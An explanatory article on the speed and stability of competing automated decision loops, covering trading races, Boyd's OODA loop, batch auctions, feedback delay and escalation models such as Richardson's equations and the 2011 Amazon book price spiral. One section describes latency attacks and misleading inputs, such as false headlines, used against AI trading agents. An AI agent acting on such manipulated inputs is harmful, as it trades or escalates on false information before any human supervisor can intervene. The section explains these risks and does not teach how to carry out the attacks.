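# Speed and Stability of Automated Decision Loops in Competition Between AI Systems

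## What a fast automated decision loop is

An automated decision loop is a repeated cycle in which a computer system observes its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and observes the result. Such loops run in securities trading, online pricing, computer games, network defence and some weapons, and many of them face rivals. The system that acts first may seize an opportunity before its rivals can, so owners have a reason to pay for speed. An opponent may try to slow a fast system down or deceive it. Systems that react to one another also sometimes push each other into extreme behaviour. This danger became widely known after the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour.

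### Where the time goes

A trading agent might use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce it. Suppose a news agency reports that a company has won a large contract. The agent's data feed captures the headline while the company's share trades at $100.00, the model's output indicates that the share is worth more, and the agent sends an order to buy. By then, other buyers have pushed the price to $100.40, so the agent pays more than planned or buys nothing, although its decision suited the $100.00 price.

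The delay has four parts. The times below are illustrations, not measurements, in thousandths of a second (ms).

| Part | What happens | Time taken | Time since the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The feed turns the headline and price into input for the model | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Computing | The model processes the input and produces the answer "buy" | 800 ms | 840 ms |
| Queueing | The order waits behind others for the firm's credit check | 150 ms | 990 ms |
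| Acting | The order travels to the exchange and trades | 10 ms | 1,000 ms |

Latency is the time from an observation to the system's response, here 840 ms. Action age is the time from the observation to when the action takes effect, here one second. The distinction comes from *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI models in video games that kept running while the models computed. Requests can also queue earlier, for a free processor, and that wait counts towards latency.

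One of their examples comes from Snake, a game in which the player steers a growing snake around a board. The game advanced one step every 667 ms. A model observed a position in which turning left was safe and answered "left", but the answer took 824 ms. By then the snake had moved down a square, and the turn took it into a fatal obstacle. A response in 700 ms would also have missed the step. When a system acts on a fixed schedule, a small reduction in latency may therefore have no effect, while a slightly larger one changes the outcome. The trading agent faces a milder version of this problem, since halving its computing time from 800 to 400 ms reduces the action age by only 40%, from 1,000 to 600 ms.

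Whether 600 ms is fast depends on how fast the other traders are. A system's relative speed is its speed compared with its rivals. An agent with an action age of one second beats a rival that needs three seconds but loses to one that needs half a second. If all the agents run on the same faster computers, every delay may shrink without changing the order in which their actions arrive.

### Boyd's loop

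Much of the vocabulary for competing decision cycles comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. His OODA loop has four parts: observe (take in information), orient (form a picture of the situation), decide and act. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, traced the idea to his study of the Korean War, in which American-built F-86 fighters did consistently well against MiG-15s. Differences in armament, speed, manoeuvrability and pilot training were not enough to explain this. Boyd concluded in the briefings collected in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a posthumous edition, that a pilot needs an aircraft that can gain and lose energy faster than the opponent's while turning inside it. He called such abrupt changes "fast transients".

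Boyd was slow to define the loop, which left room for a long argument over what he meant. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article on Slightly East of New, a blog about his ideas, he used the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s. But he still described the loop as a straight sequence of four steps in 1989, and he didn't need a sketch of it until the early 1990s.

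In the popular reading of the OODA loop, the side that completes its loop faster wins. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) described this as the conventional thinking about military AI and asked whether the framework helps or limits those who use it. *Boyd's OODA Loop* (Richards, 2020) rejected the popular reading outright, saying that Boyd never claimed that going through any loop more quickly gave a decisive advantage. This is slightly overstated, because Boyd wrote on an early slide that to win "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries", and then added that it would be better still to get inside the adversary's loop.

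But Boyd's reason, given on the same slide, supports Richards more than the popular reading. He argued that a faster rhythm makes one's own side hard to predict, so opponents cannot form an accurate mental picture of what is happening. In a later briefing he called orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. On this account, speed is one means of disrupting the other side's orientation. HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, read him similarly. Tremblay, a US Marine officer, complained in his thesis *Shaping and Adapting* that simplified versions of Boyd had put absolute speed ahead of relative speed. Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, wrote in *Speed versus Quickness* (2025), a note published by Slightly East of New, that Boyd came to regard "quickness" as the crucial factor because he was describing several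 opposing loops at once, and that attention to absolute speed can mislead.

Jim Storr, a British officer whom Richards quoted, denied that there is a loop. An army division apparently takes at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, which would make a loop of 36 hours or more, yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster because they kept observing while they acted. Richards accepted this objection to the simple circle but answered that Boyd's sketch lets action flow straight from orientation, without a separate decision each time. Storr's point also applies to software. A trading system can start work on a new headline every 100 ms even if each order takes a second to reach the market, so the number of actions per second is a poor guide to the age of the information behind each action.

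Boyd's theory applies to machines in one respect: a competitor with an outdated or false picture of the situation acts badly, however quickly it acts. Boyd also wanted to produce confusion, fear and panic, but this part of the theory doesn't carry over. Richards explained part of the effect by the way a threat makes the human brain freeze, a reflex that a trading program doesn't have.

### What people mean by "speed"

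"Speed" can refer to three different changes. One is faster computation, where the same model does the same work on better hardware or closer to the action. In *The Politics of Speed*, an April 2026 opinion article for United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala gave the example of a military system that depends on a distant data centre, where a three-second delay in reaching the server could be critical. Running the model aboard the drone or ship avoids that delay, but he argued that it also makes the system harder to monitor.

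Reducing deliberation can also make a loop faster, but it can change the answer. A trading firm might replace its model with a smaller one, or have the model answer at once instead of working through the problem. In tests by Pan and colleagues, mean response times ranged from about a quarter of a second for a model that scores a fixed list of choices to about 19 seconds for the language model GPT-6.1-sol. Part of that gap may come from differences between the models other than how much they deliberate.

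The largest saving often comes from removing human approval. If a person at the trading firm must confirm each order and takes 30 seconds, the model's latency is still 840 ms, but the action age rises from one second to 31, and a faster chip would barely reduce it. Marwala's statement that algorithms now compress decisions from hours of human deliberation into seconds or milliseconds combines all three changes, although people accounted for most of those hours.

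A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act without their approval, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself but they can interrupt it. Supervision from on the loop does not slow the system, but it can only limit the damage after a first mistake, and how well it does so depends on how fast the system acts. If the system sends one order a second and the supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a fault and press stop, about ten faulty orders will already have gone out.

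How much is lost when people leave the loop is disputed. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that AI cannot reliably support, let alone replace, human understanding of the strategic environment, and that growing dependence on AI makes human involvement more important. The paper does not test this argument, and it predates the current generation of language models. Because the argument is about strategic judgement, it applies less to automating narrow, repetitive choices such as blocking a suspicious network connection.

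### Slowing an opponent and misleading it

Boyd's briefings recommend stretching out the adversary's time and clouding or distorting what he observes. For automated systems, these are separate kinds of interference. A latency attack is an input made to increase the time or computation a model needs, whether or not its answer changes. For example, a rival might publish a long, tangled announcement that takes the trading agent's model eight seconds to process instead of 0.8. The agent then reaches the correct conclusion too late to use it. A misleading attack is an input or behaviour made to produce a wrong decision, whether or not it also slows the model. For example, a false headline about a contract can lead the agent to buy it by mistake, at its usual speed.

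Speed does not protect an agent from the false headline and may make matters worse, since a fast agent trades before anyone issues a correction. *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes this weakness in AI agents, which run their loops on observations and orientation that they have no good grounds to trust. It proposes protecting the integrity of input, processing and output, which is a separate task from making the loop faster.

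The two effects can occur together. *Colonel John Boyds Thoughts on Disruption*, an article on Boyd's account of how opponents collapse, notes that uncertainty and doubt reduce both the speed and the quality of decisions. Contradictory reports might likewise lead a language model to generate a longer chain of reasoning and still give a wrong answer. An experimenter would need to record both the answers and the time taken to detect both effects.

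*Algorithmic Stability*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes war games in which players chose which layer of a rival's military network to attack: sensing, processing, communicating, decision or effectors (the weapons and other equipment that carry out an action). These layers resemble the four parts of the trading agent's delay. Jamming a communication link can delay an action even if the model has finished its work.

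### Settling and escalating

A loop is stable if a disturbance dies out and unstable if it grows. Suppose two trading agents both sell when a price falls. A ten-cent drop leads to sales that lower the price by another five cents, that drop leads to sales that lower it by two or three more, and soon the price stops moving. If both agents react more strongly, the same ten-cent drop could lead to sales that lower the price by another twelve cents, and the next round would lower it by even more. The price then keeps falling until something outside the loop stops it, such as a buyer with other motives, an empty account, or a halt (a rule that stops automated action when a set limit is crossed). The two cases differ in gain, which is how strongly a system reacts to a given change in what it observes.

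Marwala described a military version as a thought experiment. One state's AI system estimates a 70 per cent likelihood that a rival will attack, so the state takes up a defensive posture. The rival's system classifies the posture as a sign of imminent attack, and the rival's own preparations then appear to confirm the first estimate. This can happen even if neither side intends to attack. Writers call the extreme form a flash war, a hypothetical conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. CSIS objected that researchers had not tested such claims and had often overlooked the chance that better information would calm a crisis. A fast loop can also be stable, since two fast systems with low gain can settle quickly. But if a loop is unstable, faster systems react to each other more times before a supervisor can notice.

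### The questions and the evidence

Three questions follow. When does competition between automated systems become a speed race, in which each side invests in speed because the first to act wins? How can an opponent slow or mislead a fast system? And when do systems that react to each other escalate instead of stabilizing?

The evidence comes from very different kinds of research. Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether any real market or battlefield meets them. Contests between AI systems measure actual performance, though under the artificial rules of a game. Attack experiments show that an input can slow or mislead a particular model in the laboratory, but not how often opponents manage this in practice. Simulations let researchers change one condition at a time in a simplified world. War games record what people choose in an imagined crisis, and the groups are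 often small (the CSIS games had 29 players). Field measurements capture deployed systems at work but seldom reveal what software each participant ran. Case reports explain single failures that were noticed because something went badly wrong.

Much of the field evidence also concerns older, rule-based programs, in which people have written down the conditions and the responses, such as selling 1,000 shares if the price falls by two per cent within a minute. Such a program's gain is written in the code, its computing time hardly varies, and an investigator can trace a failure to a particular line. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data. Its computing time can vary with the length of the input and of the reasoning it generates, and its developers have to estimate its gain by testing, with no assurance that it will react the same way to an unfamiliar event. For example, CSIS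 argued that a warning system trained on the historical record would probably treat war as unlikely, because wars are rare in the data, whereas Marwala imagined a system that raises the alarm easily. If the system were rule-based, one could settle the disagreement by looking up the threshold.

Some findings about rule-based trading therefore apply to learned models better than others. An exchange that fills the earliest order first does so whatever kind of program sent it, and a large sale lowers the price in either case, so evidence on the value of arriving first should hold for any system fast enough to compete. A language model that needs most of a second is too slow to compete with a program that responds in a small fraction of a millisecond. Evidence about how rule-based programs fail, or how rivals deceive them, applies much less well to learned models, because a learned model may avoid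 a mistake that a rule repeats every time its condition is met, and make another that nobody wrote into it.

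## Theory: when being faster wins

Most stock exchanges keep a list of standing offers to buy and sell, and process incoming orders one at a time as they arrive. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that this design itself creates a speed race. The paper's economic model treats a firm's reaction as mechanical, so it fits simple rule-based programs best. A second economic model is needed to account for the possibility that a learned model may decide better if it computes for longer.

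### The race for a stale price

Suppose a trading firm offers to buy a share at $99.99 and to sell it at $100.01. It earns the two-cent gap, called the spread, when one investor sells to it and another buys from it. Then the price of a closely related contract jumps on another exchange, and every firm can see that the share is now worth $100.10. The offer to sell at $100.01 is now stale, and whoever buys at that price gains nine cents at the firm's expense.

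The posting firm sends a message to cancel, its rivals send orders to buy, and the exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. If ten equally fast firms react, one to cancel and nine to buy, and their messages arrive in random order, the posting firm loses nine times in ten. These losses come from arriving late rather than from misjudgment, so better analysis would not prevent them.

These openings recur all day. Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that related prices that move together on a human timescale diverge over millionths of a second, so a jump in one leaves the other briefly out of date. Firms that post offers therefore race to update them before rivals can take them at the old price. The posting firms also widen their spreads to cover the losses they expect from this race, so ordinary investors pay more to trade.

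### Why both firms pay

An illustrative example with two firms shows why neither can opt out of the race for speed. The prize is worth 100, equally fast firms each win it half the time, and a faster connection costs 30. The table gives one firm's average profit.

| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays slow | 50 | 0 |
| Firm buys speed | 70 | 20 |

Buying speed raises the firm's profit from 50 to 70 if the rival stays slow, and from 0 to 20 if the rival buys speed too. Investing is the better choice either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both invest and earn 20 each instead of the 50 each they would have earned by staying slow. Together they spend 60 on equipment that adds nothing to the prize. A promise to stay slow would not hold, because either firm could gain 20 by breaking it. Aldridge also describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

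The dilemma disappears if speed costs more than half the prize. At a cost of 60, a firm that invests alone makes 40 instead of 50, and a firm that matches a fast rival loses 10, so both stay slow. At a cost of 30, a third fast firm would still make about 3, but a fourth would lose 5, so three firms would spend a total of 90 to divide a prize of 100.

The race also does not stop once every firm has the faster connection. The prize depends on relative speed, so if a still faster connection goes on sale for another 30, the same table applies again.

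### What the race depends on

The result that the faster system wins holds only when the prize goes to whoever is first, all the competitors can see the same signal, and further thought adds little.

Suppose instead that the faster firm gets 60 and the slower one 40. If only one firm buys speed, it nets 30, less than the 50 it would get if both stayed slow, and matching a fast rival nets 20 instead of 40. Neither firm therefore invests. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated exchange with a gradual reward of this kind, in which agents get steadily worse prices the later they respond. Agents there still gain from being faster, but only until saving another millisecond costs more than the better price is worth.

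If only one firm knows the news, it has nobody to race, but it needs to avoid revealing what it knows. Aldridge describes Albert Kyle's classic 1985 model of this case, in which an informed trader hides orders among those of people who trade for unrelated reasons. The posting firm still loses to such a trader, but a faster connection would not help the posting firm, because it has no signal to react to. The informed firm has to race again if a second firm learns the news, or if an announcement is about to make it public.

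The last condition fails when quick answers are often wrong. *Late but Valuable* (2026) compared fast and thinking modes of a language model on 1,200 problems in which the model had to accept, reject or continue. When timing was ignored, the thinking mode chose the optimal action in 668 problems and the fast mode in 74. These counts exaggerate the benefit, because 767 of the fast mode's errors were almost as good as the optimal action, but thinking still reduced the average loss compared with the optimal action from 0.268 to 0.057. A firm that arrives first with the fast mode's answer might buy something it should have refused. The same tests detected no difference between medium and high amounts of thinking, so the benefit seems to level off.

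### How long to think

In a task where nothing changes while the system computes, only the quality of the answer counts. For changing environments, Kang and colleagues score an action against the state of the world when it lands:

payoff = R(action based on the observation at time t, state of the world at time t + Δ)

R is the scoring rule and Δ is the delay. As defined, Δ includes only the model's computing time, but in a system with queues and network links it should include the whole action age. Under this rule, the trading agent's late order scores worse than a prompt one.

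A simple illustrative model gives the best time to act. Let t be the thinking time and let decision quality be 1 − exp(−t/T). Quality starts at zero, reaches 63% of its maximum after T seconds, and then improves more and more slowly. The opportunity survives until time t with probability exp(−Lt), where L is the rate at which rivals or events remove it. The expected payoff is the product of the two:

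V(t) = (1 − exp(−t/T)) × exp(−Lt)

A little more thought adds quality at the rate exp(−t/T)/T, but it puts the quality already reached at risk at the rate L. The best moment to act is when the gain equals the expected loss, that is, when exp(−t/T)/T = L(1 − exp(−t/T)). Solving for t gives:

best thinking time = T ln(1 + 1/(LT))

With T = 1 second, the results are:

| L (per second) | Average life of the opportunity | Best thinking time | Decision quality | Chance the opportunity is still open | Expected payoff |
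|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 s | 2.4 s | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 s | 0.69 s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.1 s | 0.095 s | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.035 |

Competition shortens deliberation but doesn't reduce it to zero, because in this model the thinking system's instant answer has no quality. When opportunities vanish very quickly, the best thinking time is close to their average life, but the thinking system then earns very little. At L = 10, an instant rule with a quality of only 0.04 would beat it, whereas at L = 0.1 the rule would need a quality above 0.72. This is one reason to expect simple programs in the fastest markets and learned models in slower ones.

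A fixed delay, such as the travel time to the exchange, doesn't change the best thinking time, because it reduces the payoff by the same proportion however long the system thinks. Cutting the delay by 100 ms raises the payoff by 1% at L = 0.1, but multiplies it by 2.7 at L = 10.

The assumption that L is constant is a strong one. If a rival always answers after exactly half a second, the opportunity disappears all at once rather than gradually, and the best time to act is just before then. If rivals respond to competition by thinking less, L rises and the best thinking time falls again. An opponent may also use the player's thinking time to prepare. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) models games with a clock, such as chess, where both players can prepare during one player's turn but only that player's clock runs down. An attack may become available before the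 defence against it does, so the player may have to move before proving that the move is best.

A real system's quality curve is rarely known in advance, and extra computation doesn't always improve results steadily. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives a more general rule for a system that computes in steps: stop when acting now is worth at least as much as the best later result minus a penalty for the steps needed to reach it. Looking only one step ahead can make the system stop too early. Suppose acting now is worth 50, acting after one more step 49 and acting after two more steps 60, with a penalty of 3 per step. One more step yields 49 − 3 = 46, which is worse than acting now, but two yield 60 − 6 = 54, so the system should continue.

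Training has to account for the time that thinking takes. In *Engagement Process* (2026), a learning agent chose among five thinking modes, and the more accurate modes were slower. After training in a simulation where thinking took no time, it chose the slowest mode in more than 93% of episodes. When the test counted thinking time, 79% of episodes timed out.

### Efficiency as a second route to speed

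Faster hardware and algorithms that need less work per decision both reduce T, the time a system needs to reach a given quality. If T falls from 1 second to 0.5 while L stays at 1, the best thinking time falls only from 0.69 to 0.55 seconds. Quality rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and the expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.38. The system uses part of the time saved to answer sooner and the rest to improve the decision.

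Using a smaller model reduces computation, and so does storing the model's numbers less precisely. Language models commonly use 16 bits for each number. According to Kang and colleagues, using 8 bits can make a model up to twice as fast with almost no loss of quality, while using 4 bits can make it up to four times as fast but often severely reduces quality. They therefore used 4 bits only in the parts of the model that tolerated it. In both their trading simulation and a fighting game, the best setting was between the slowest and the fastest.

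An efficient algorithm that gives equally good answers is a full substitute for a faster chip, since only the value of T matters. If the algorithm lowers quality, the loss worth accepting depends on how quickly opportunities vanish. In the illustrative model, halving T makes up for a 13% loss of quality at L = 0.1, 35% at L = 1 and 48% at L = 10. A firm in a fast market can therefore accept compression that would not be worthwhile in a slower one.

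Distillation trains a small model to imitate a better but slower decision-maker. The small model may then lose because of delay or because its decisions are worse, and a faster chip helps only with delay. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*. They trained a small model to play a shooting game by imitating a scripted teacher, a program that read the enemies' exact positions. They also made the teacher wait as long as the small model did before each decision. Any accuracy the teacher lost by waiting showed the effect of delay, and the remaining gap between the waiting teacher and the small model was due mostly to the small model's worse decisions.

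On one computer, delay and lower decision quality each reduced shooting accuracy by roughly six to nine percentage points. On another, the loss from delay vanished but a quality gap of 5.6 points remained, so only better training could help there. In a simulated conveyor line, the difference in quality also disappeared once delays exceeded the 400 ms deadline, because good decisions were no more useful than bad ones after the part had passed.

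A system can also compute answers in advance. Before a scheduled inflation figure is released, the trading agent could work out what to do for each plausible number, then look up the answer when the figure appears. Doing the slow work before the release can save more time than a faster chip would, but it doesn't help with a headline that nobody foresaw.

An efficient algorithm, like a faster chip, helps little if each order waits for human approval. Efficiency doesn't end the investment dilemma either, because rivals can adopt the same methods. If speed costs 5 instead of 30, two firms splitting a prize of 100 keep 45 each, but up to 20 fast firms can now cover their costs. If 20 firms compete, the whole prize is again spent on speed.

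### Batch auctions and the cost of waiting

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges use batch auctions instead of rewarding the first order to arrive. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and treats them as simultaneous. It then trades them at a single price that balances supply and demand.

A one-millisecond lead now matters only if the signal arrives in the last millisecond of the interval, when the faster firm can still get an order in and the slower one can't. With a 100 ms interval, that happens 1% of the time. In the two-firm example, the faster firm then wins the whole prize instead of half, so the lead is worth 0.5 on average, far less than its cost of 30.

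The prize also shrinks. In the other 99 cases, the posting firm has time to cancel its stale offer. If it fails to cancel, rivals who want the share must outbid one another, which pushes the price up from $100.01 towards $100.10. In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that continuous markets implicitly assume infinitely fast computers, whereas batching "respects the limits of computers".

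Batching protects slower traders only against leads that are short compared with the interval between auctions. A program that reacts in one millisecond could take part in about eight auctions before a language model that needs 800 ms took part in its first. In the model of *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020), more frequent auctions also make it more likely that only one fast trader reaches a given auction and can exploit the news without competition. Faster trading in this model brings more rivals into each auction and so improves prices, whereas in a continuous market it worsens them. Batching still reduces fast traders' profits from information compared with continuous trading.

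Longer intervals also have a drawback, because news that arrives just after one auction can't affect the price until the next. Du and Zhu (2017), in *What is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?*, weighed this delay against a disadvantage of trading too often. In their model, a large order moves the price against the trader who sends it, so traders split their orders. The more auctions they expect, the less they trade in each. Between news arrivals, this caution outweighs the benefit of more chances to trade, so shares move too slowly to the people who value them most.

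The best frequency therefore depends on the timing of news. If news comes on a schedule and the traders start out alike, there should be one auction for each release. Extra auctions in between would only encourage traders to hold back. But if news comes at random, the market needs to be open far more often. Du and Zhu showed that the best number of auctions per day is at least:

(nα/2 − 1/3) × μ

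Here n is the number of traders, μ is the average number of news arrivals per day, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as traders have more reason to fear that others are better informed. As the number of traders grows, they compete more strongly and hold back less, so delay becomes the larger problem.

For futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, Du and Zhu counted about 9,840 trading accounts and 163 relevant news articles a day. With α = 1, the formula gives 9.7 auctions a second, or about 1,944 a second if every price change counts as news. For the shares of small companies, the best interval between auctions was seconds or minutes. They warned that only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

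These results are less damaging to batch auctions than they first appear. An auction every tenth of a second is close to the lower estimate for S&P 500 futures and faster than the lower estimates for the other three contracts they studied. But it is too slow for all four if every price change is news. Even the fastest market in their model is a series of auctions. They also measured only how well trading moves assets to the people who value them most. They left out the money that firms waste on speed, which was the main concern of Budish and his colleagues, and which a regulator would also have to count.

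*Welfare and Optimal Trading Frequency in Dynamic Double Auctions*, by Du and Zhu, uses an earlier version of the model and finds that fast traders prefer the highest feasible trading frequency, while slow traders tend to prefer a lower one.

Kuhle (2022), in *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage*, argued that batching may be an unnecessary restriction and that traders should be able to choose when their orders take effect. An investor in Albany who splits an order between New York and Chicago can't make both parts arrive together, and a fast trader who sees the first can reach the other exchange within about 4 ms. Kuhle calculated that 96% of such orders are exposed. If the investor could tell both exchanges to act 150 ms after sending, more than 99% would execute together. This would keep investors from revealing their own plans, but it would not help a firm when outside news makes its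 posted price stale.

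## Theory: when reacting systems settle and when they escalate

A race for a stale price ends when one firm's order reaches the exchange. But the trade changes the price, other programs react to the change, and the first program then reacts to them. Whether these reactions die out depends largely on gain and delay, and a single program is enough to show how.

### One loop that acts on old information

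Suppose a firm runs a rule-based program to keep its holding of a share at zero. Let x(t) be the number of excess shares at time t. The program sells at a rate proportional to the excess as it stood d seconds earlier:

x′(t) = −k x(t − d)

Here x′ is the rate at which the excess changes, k is the gain and d is the delay, which corresponds to the action age. With k = 2 per second, an excess of 100 shares leads to sales of 200 shares per second. Without a delay, sales slow as the excess shrinks, and the holding settles at zero. With a delay, the program may keep selling after the holding reaches zero, because its information still shows an excess. The firm then owes shares, and the program has to buy them back.

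The table shows what happens if the firm switches the program on when it holds 100 shares.

| Delay | kd | Successive extremes of the holding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.2 | 100, then a smooth fall to zero |
| 0.5 s | 1 | 100, −50, +24 |
| 1 s | 2 | 100, −150, +208 |

The errors die out only if kd is below π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly that value, the holding keeps swinging in a steady wave, x(t) = cos(kt). The slope of this wave is −k sin(kt), which equals −k cos(kt − π/2), so the wave satisfies the equation when kd = π/2. Each full swing then takes four times the delay. With k = 2 per second, the delay must stay under about 0.79 seconds for the errors to die out. To avoid overshooting zero at all, kd must be at most about 0.37, which for the same k means a delay of about 0.18 seconds or less.

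Cutting the delay alone can therefore stabilise a loop, as it does when the delay falls from 1 second to 0.5. Raising the gain can undo this. At 0.5 seconds, a gain of 4 brings kd back to 2, and the swings grow as before, but twice as fast. So a faster computer makes this loop safer only if the firm doesn't use the extra speed to react more strongly.

### Two parties that react to each other

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who turned to the study of war, described arms races with a pair of equations. In their simplest form they are:

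x′ = ay − mx

y′ = bx − ny

The variables x and y are the two sides' armaments, measured from their equilibrium levels. The gains a and b set how strongly each side builds in response to the other. The coefficients m and n represent restraint, such as the cost of keeping a large force. Richardson also included constants for standing grievances, which shift the equilibrium but don't affect whether the race settles.

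The pair is stable if mn exceeds ab. In the illustrative cases below, all the coefficients are per day.

| Case | a, b | m, n | ab | mn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.25 | 1 | A joint build-up halves every 1.4 days |
| One side's reaction triples | 1.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.75 | 1 | It eventually halves every 5.2 days |
| Both reactions triple | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 | 2.25 | 1 | It doubles every 1.4 days |
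| Reactions and restraint both triple | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 | 2.25 | 9 | It halves every 11 hours |

If everything triples, the two sides go through the same events in a third of the time. The danger comes from speeding up only part of the loop. Software might let both sides respond to each other within minutes while restraint still depends on budgets and officials, which would raise a and b but leave m and n unchanged. The second row shows that one side speeding up alone can remove most of the stability margin without causing a runaway.

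Delay works differently here than in the single loop, and its effect depends on where it occurs. Suppose both reactions have tripled, so that armaments double every 1.4 days. If each side learns of the other's armaments a day late, they still grow, but double every 3.3 days. In these equations, delaying the reactions to a rival slows the escalation of an unstable race but can't make the race stable. Delaying the restraint can make a stable race unstable, which happens in the starting case once each side's restraint responds to its own armaments more than about 1.2 days late.

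These results depend on coefficients that nobody can measure directly for a real government. They show what kind of change would be dangerous, but war games are better evidence of whether people facing an automated military escalation would behave this way.

### A book for $23 million

Two booksellers on Amazon produced a real escalation of this kind in April 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by Michael Eisen, reports that a member of his biology laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

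Eisen watched the page and worked out both sellers' rules from the prices. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook's price rose to 1.270589 times profnath's. One full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

The recorded prices fit this figure closely. Eisen saw bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57 early in the episode, and it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. This 6.7-fold increase takes eight cycles at a factor of 1.2684 per cycle. The sellers completed about one cycle a day, so eight cycles also agrees with Eisen's statement that the pattern held for the next week.

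Each rule made some sense by itself. Undercutting a rival by a fraction of a per cent is an ordinary way to win a sale. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy and resell it if an order came in, so it needed a margin. But with profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any mark-up above 0.17% makes the product of the two multipliers greater than one. Neither rule contained anything like Richardson's restraint, so the prices of the used copies and the absence of buyers had no effect.

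The escalation ended on 19 April, when profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Eisen took this to mean that somebody had noticed. Under the same rules, the price would take about 51 cycles to climb from $134.97 back to its peak. The multiplier determines whether the price explodes, but faster cycles leave people less time to step in. At one cycle a day, the sellers have seven weeks to look at their listings. At one cycle a second, they would have 51 seconds, and at one per millisecond, the price would pass $23 million before anyone could read it.

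### Opponents that learn

Fixed rules such as these always react the same way. A learning system adjusts to what its opponent has been doing, but two such systems can also drive each other away from a stable outcome, even in a very simple game.

Let one player choose a number x and the other a number y. The first tries to make the product f = xy small and the second tries to make it large. This is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At x = y = 0 neither can do better by moving alone, which makes that point a Nash equilibrium. Now let both players learn by gradient steps, meaning that each moves its number a little in the direction that currently improves its result:

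new x = x − hy

new y = y + hx

The step size h plays the part of gain. If x and y are both positive, x falls until it is negative, y then falls until it is negative too, and the players go round in circles. Squaring and adding the two lines gives:

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). At h = 0.1, the distance grows by about half a per cent per step and doubles in 139 steps. A smaller h slows the spiral but never stops it. The players spiral outward because each is again responding to old information, the other's position before both moved. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) showed that if the players take turns, so that the second responds to the first one's new position, they stop spiralling outward but keep circling.

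To reach the equilibrium, the players have to anticipate each other. In the extragradient method, both work out where an ordinary step would take them, check which direction would be best from there, and then step in that direction from where they started. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − h² + h⁴, where h is the step size. This factor is below one for any h between 0 and 1. At h = 0.1 the distance halves in 139 steps. At h = 1.2 the distance grows, so too large a step still destabilises the pair.

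An optimistic method gets a similar effect with less computation. It replaces y with 2y minus the previous y, on the assumption that the opponent's latest change will continue. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) proves that both methods approach the equilibrium at a steady percentage rate in a wider class of games that includes this one. For f = xy, its proof for the optimistic method uses a step of 1/40, but direct calculation shows that any step below about 0.58 works.

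Gidel and colleagues also tested these ideas by training pairs of neural networks in which one generates images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. On one design, extragradient steps combined with averaging the network's settings over time scored 8.47 on a measure of image quality, against 7.68 for ordinary simultaneous steps with the same averaging. This gain is encouraging because the mathematical guarantees don't cover networks like these. But on their other design, an optimistic method did slightly worse than ordinary steps, with 5.74 against 6.05, so anticipation doesn't reliably help outside the simple games.

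### Learning from late results

In the methods above, each player sees the result of one round before choosing its action for the next. Longer delays undermine the anticipation that made learning stable. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, studied Matching Pennies, in which two players each pick heads or tails and one of them wins if the picks match. They proved that a delay of a single round makes optimistic learners spiral away from the equilibrium. The direction of the spiral depends on the sign of:

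α = m − n + 1/2

Here m is the delay in rounds and n is the weight the learner gives its latest observation as a forecast. A positive α means an outward spiral. Ordinary learners have m = 0 and n = 0, so α is 1/2. Optimistic learners have n = 1, which lowers α to −1/2, but one round of delay raises it back to 1/2.

The remedy is to raise the weight n above the delay m. In tests with a delay of ten rounds, learners with weights of 11, 13 and 15 settled, while those with weights from 1 to 9 kept oscillating. The proof allows the players' numbers to grow without limit, unlike real probabilities, but Fujimoto and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments that kept the numbers within bounds.

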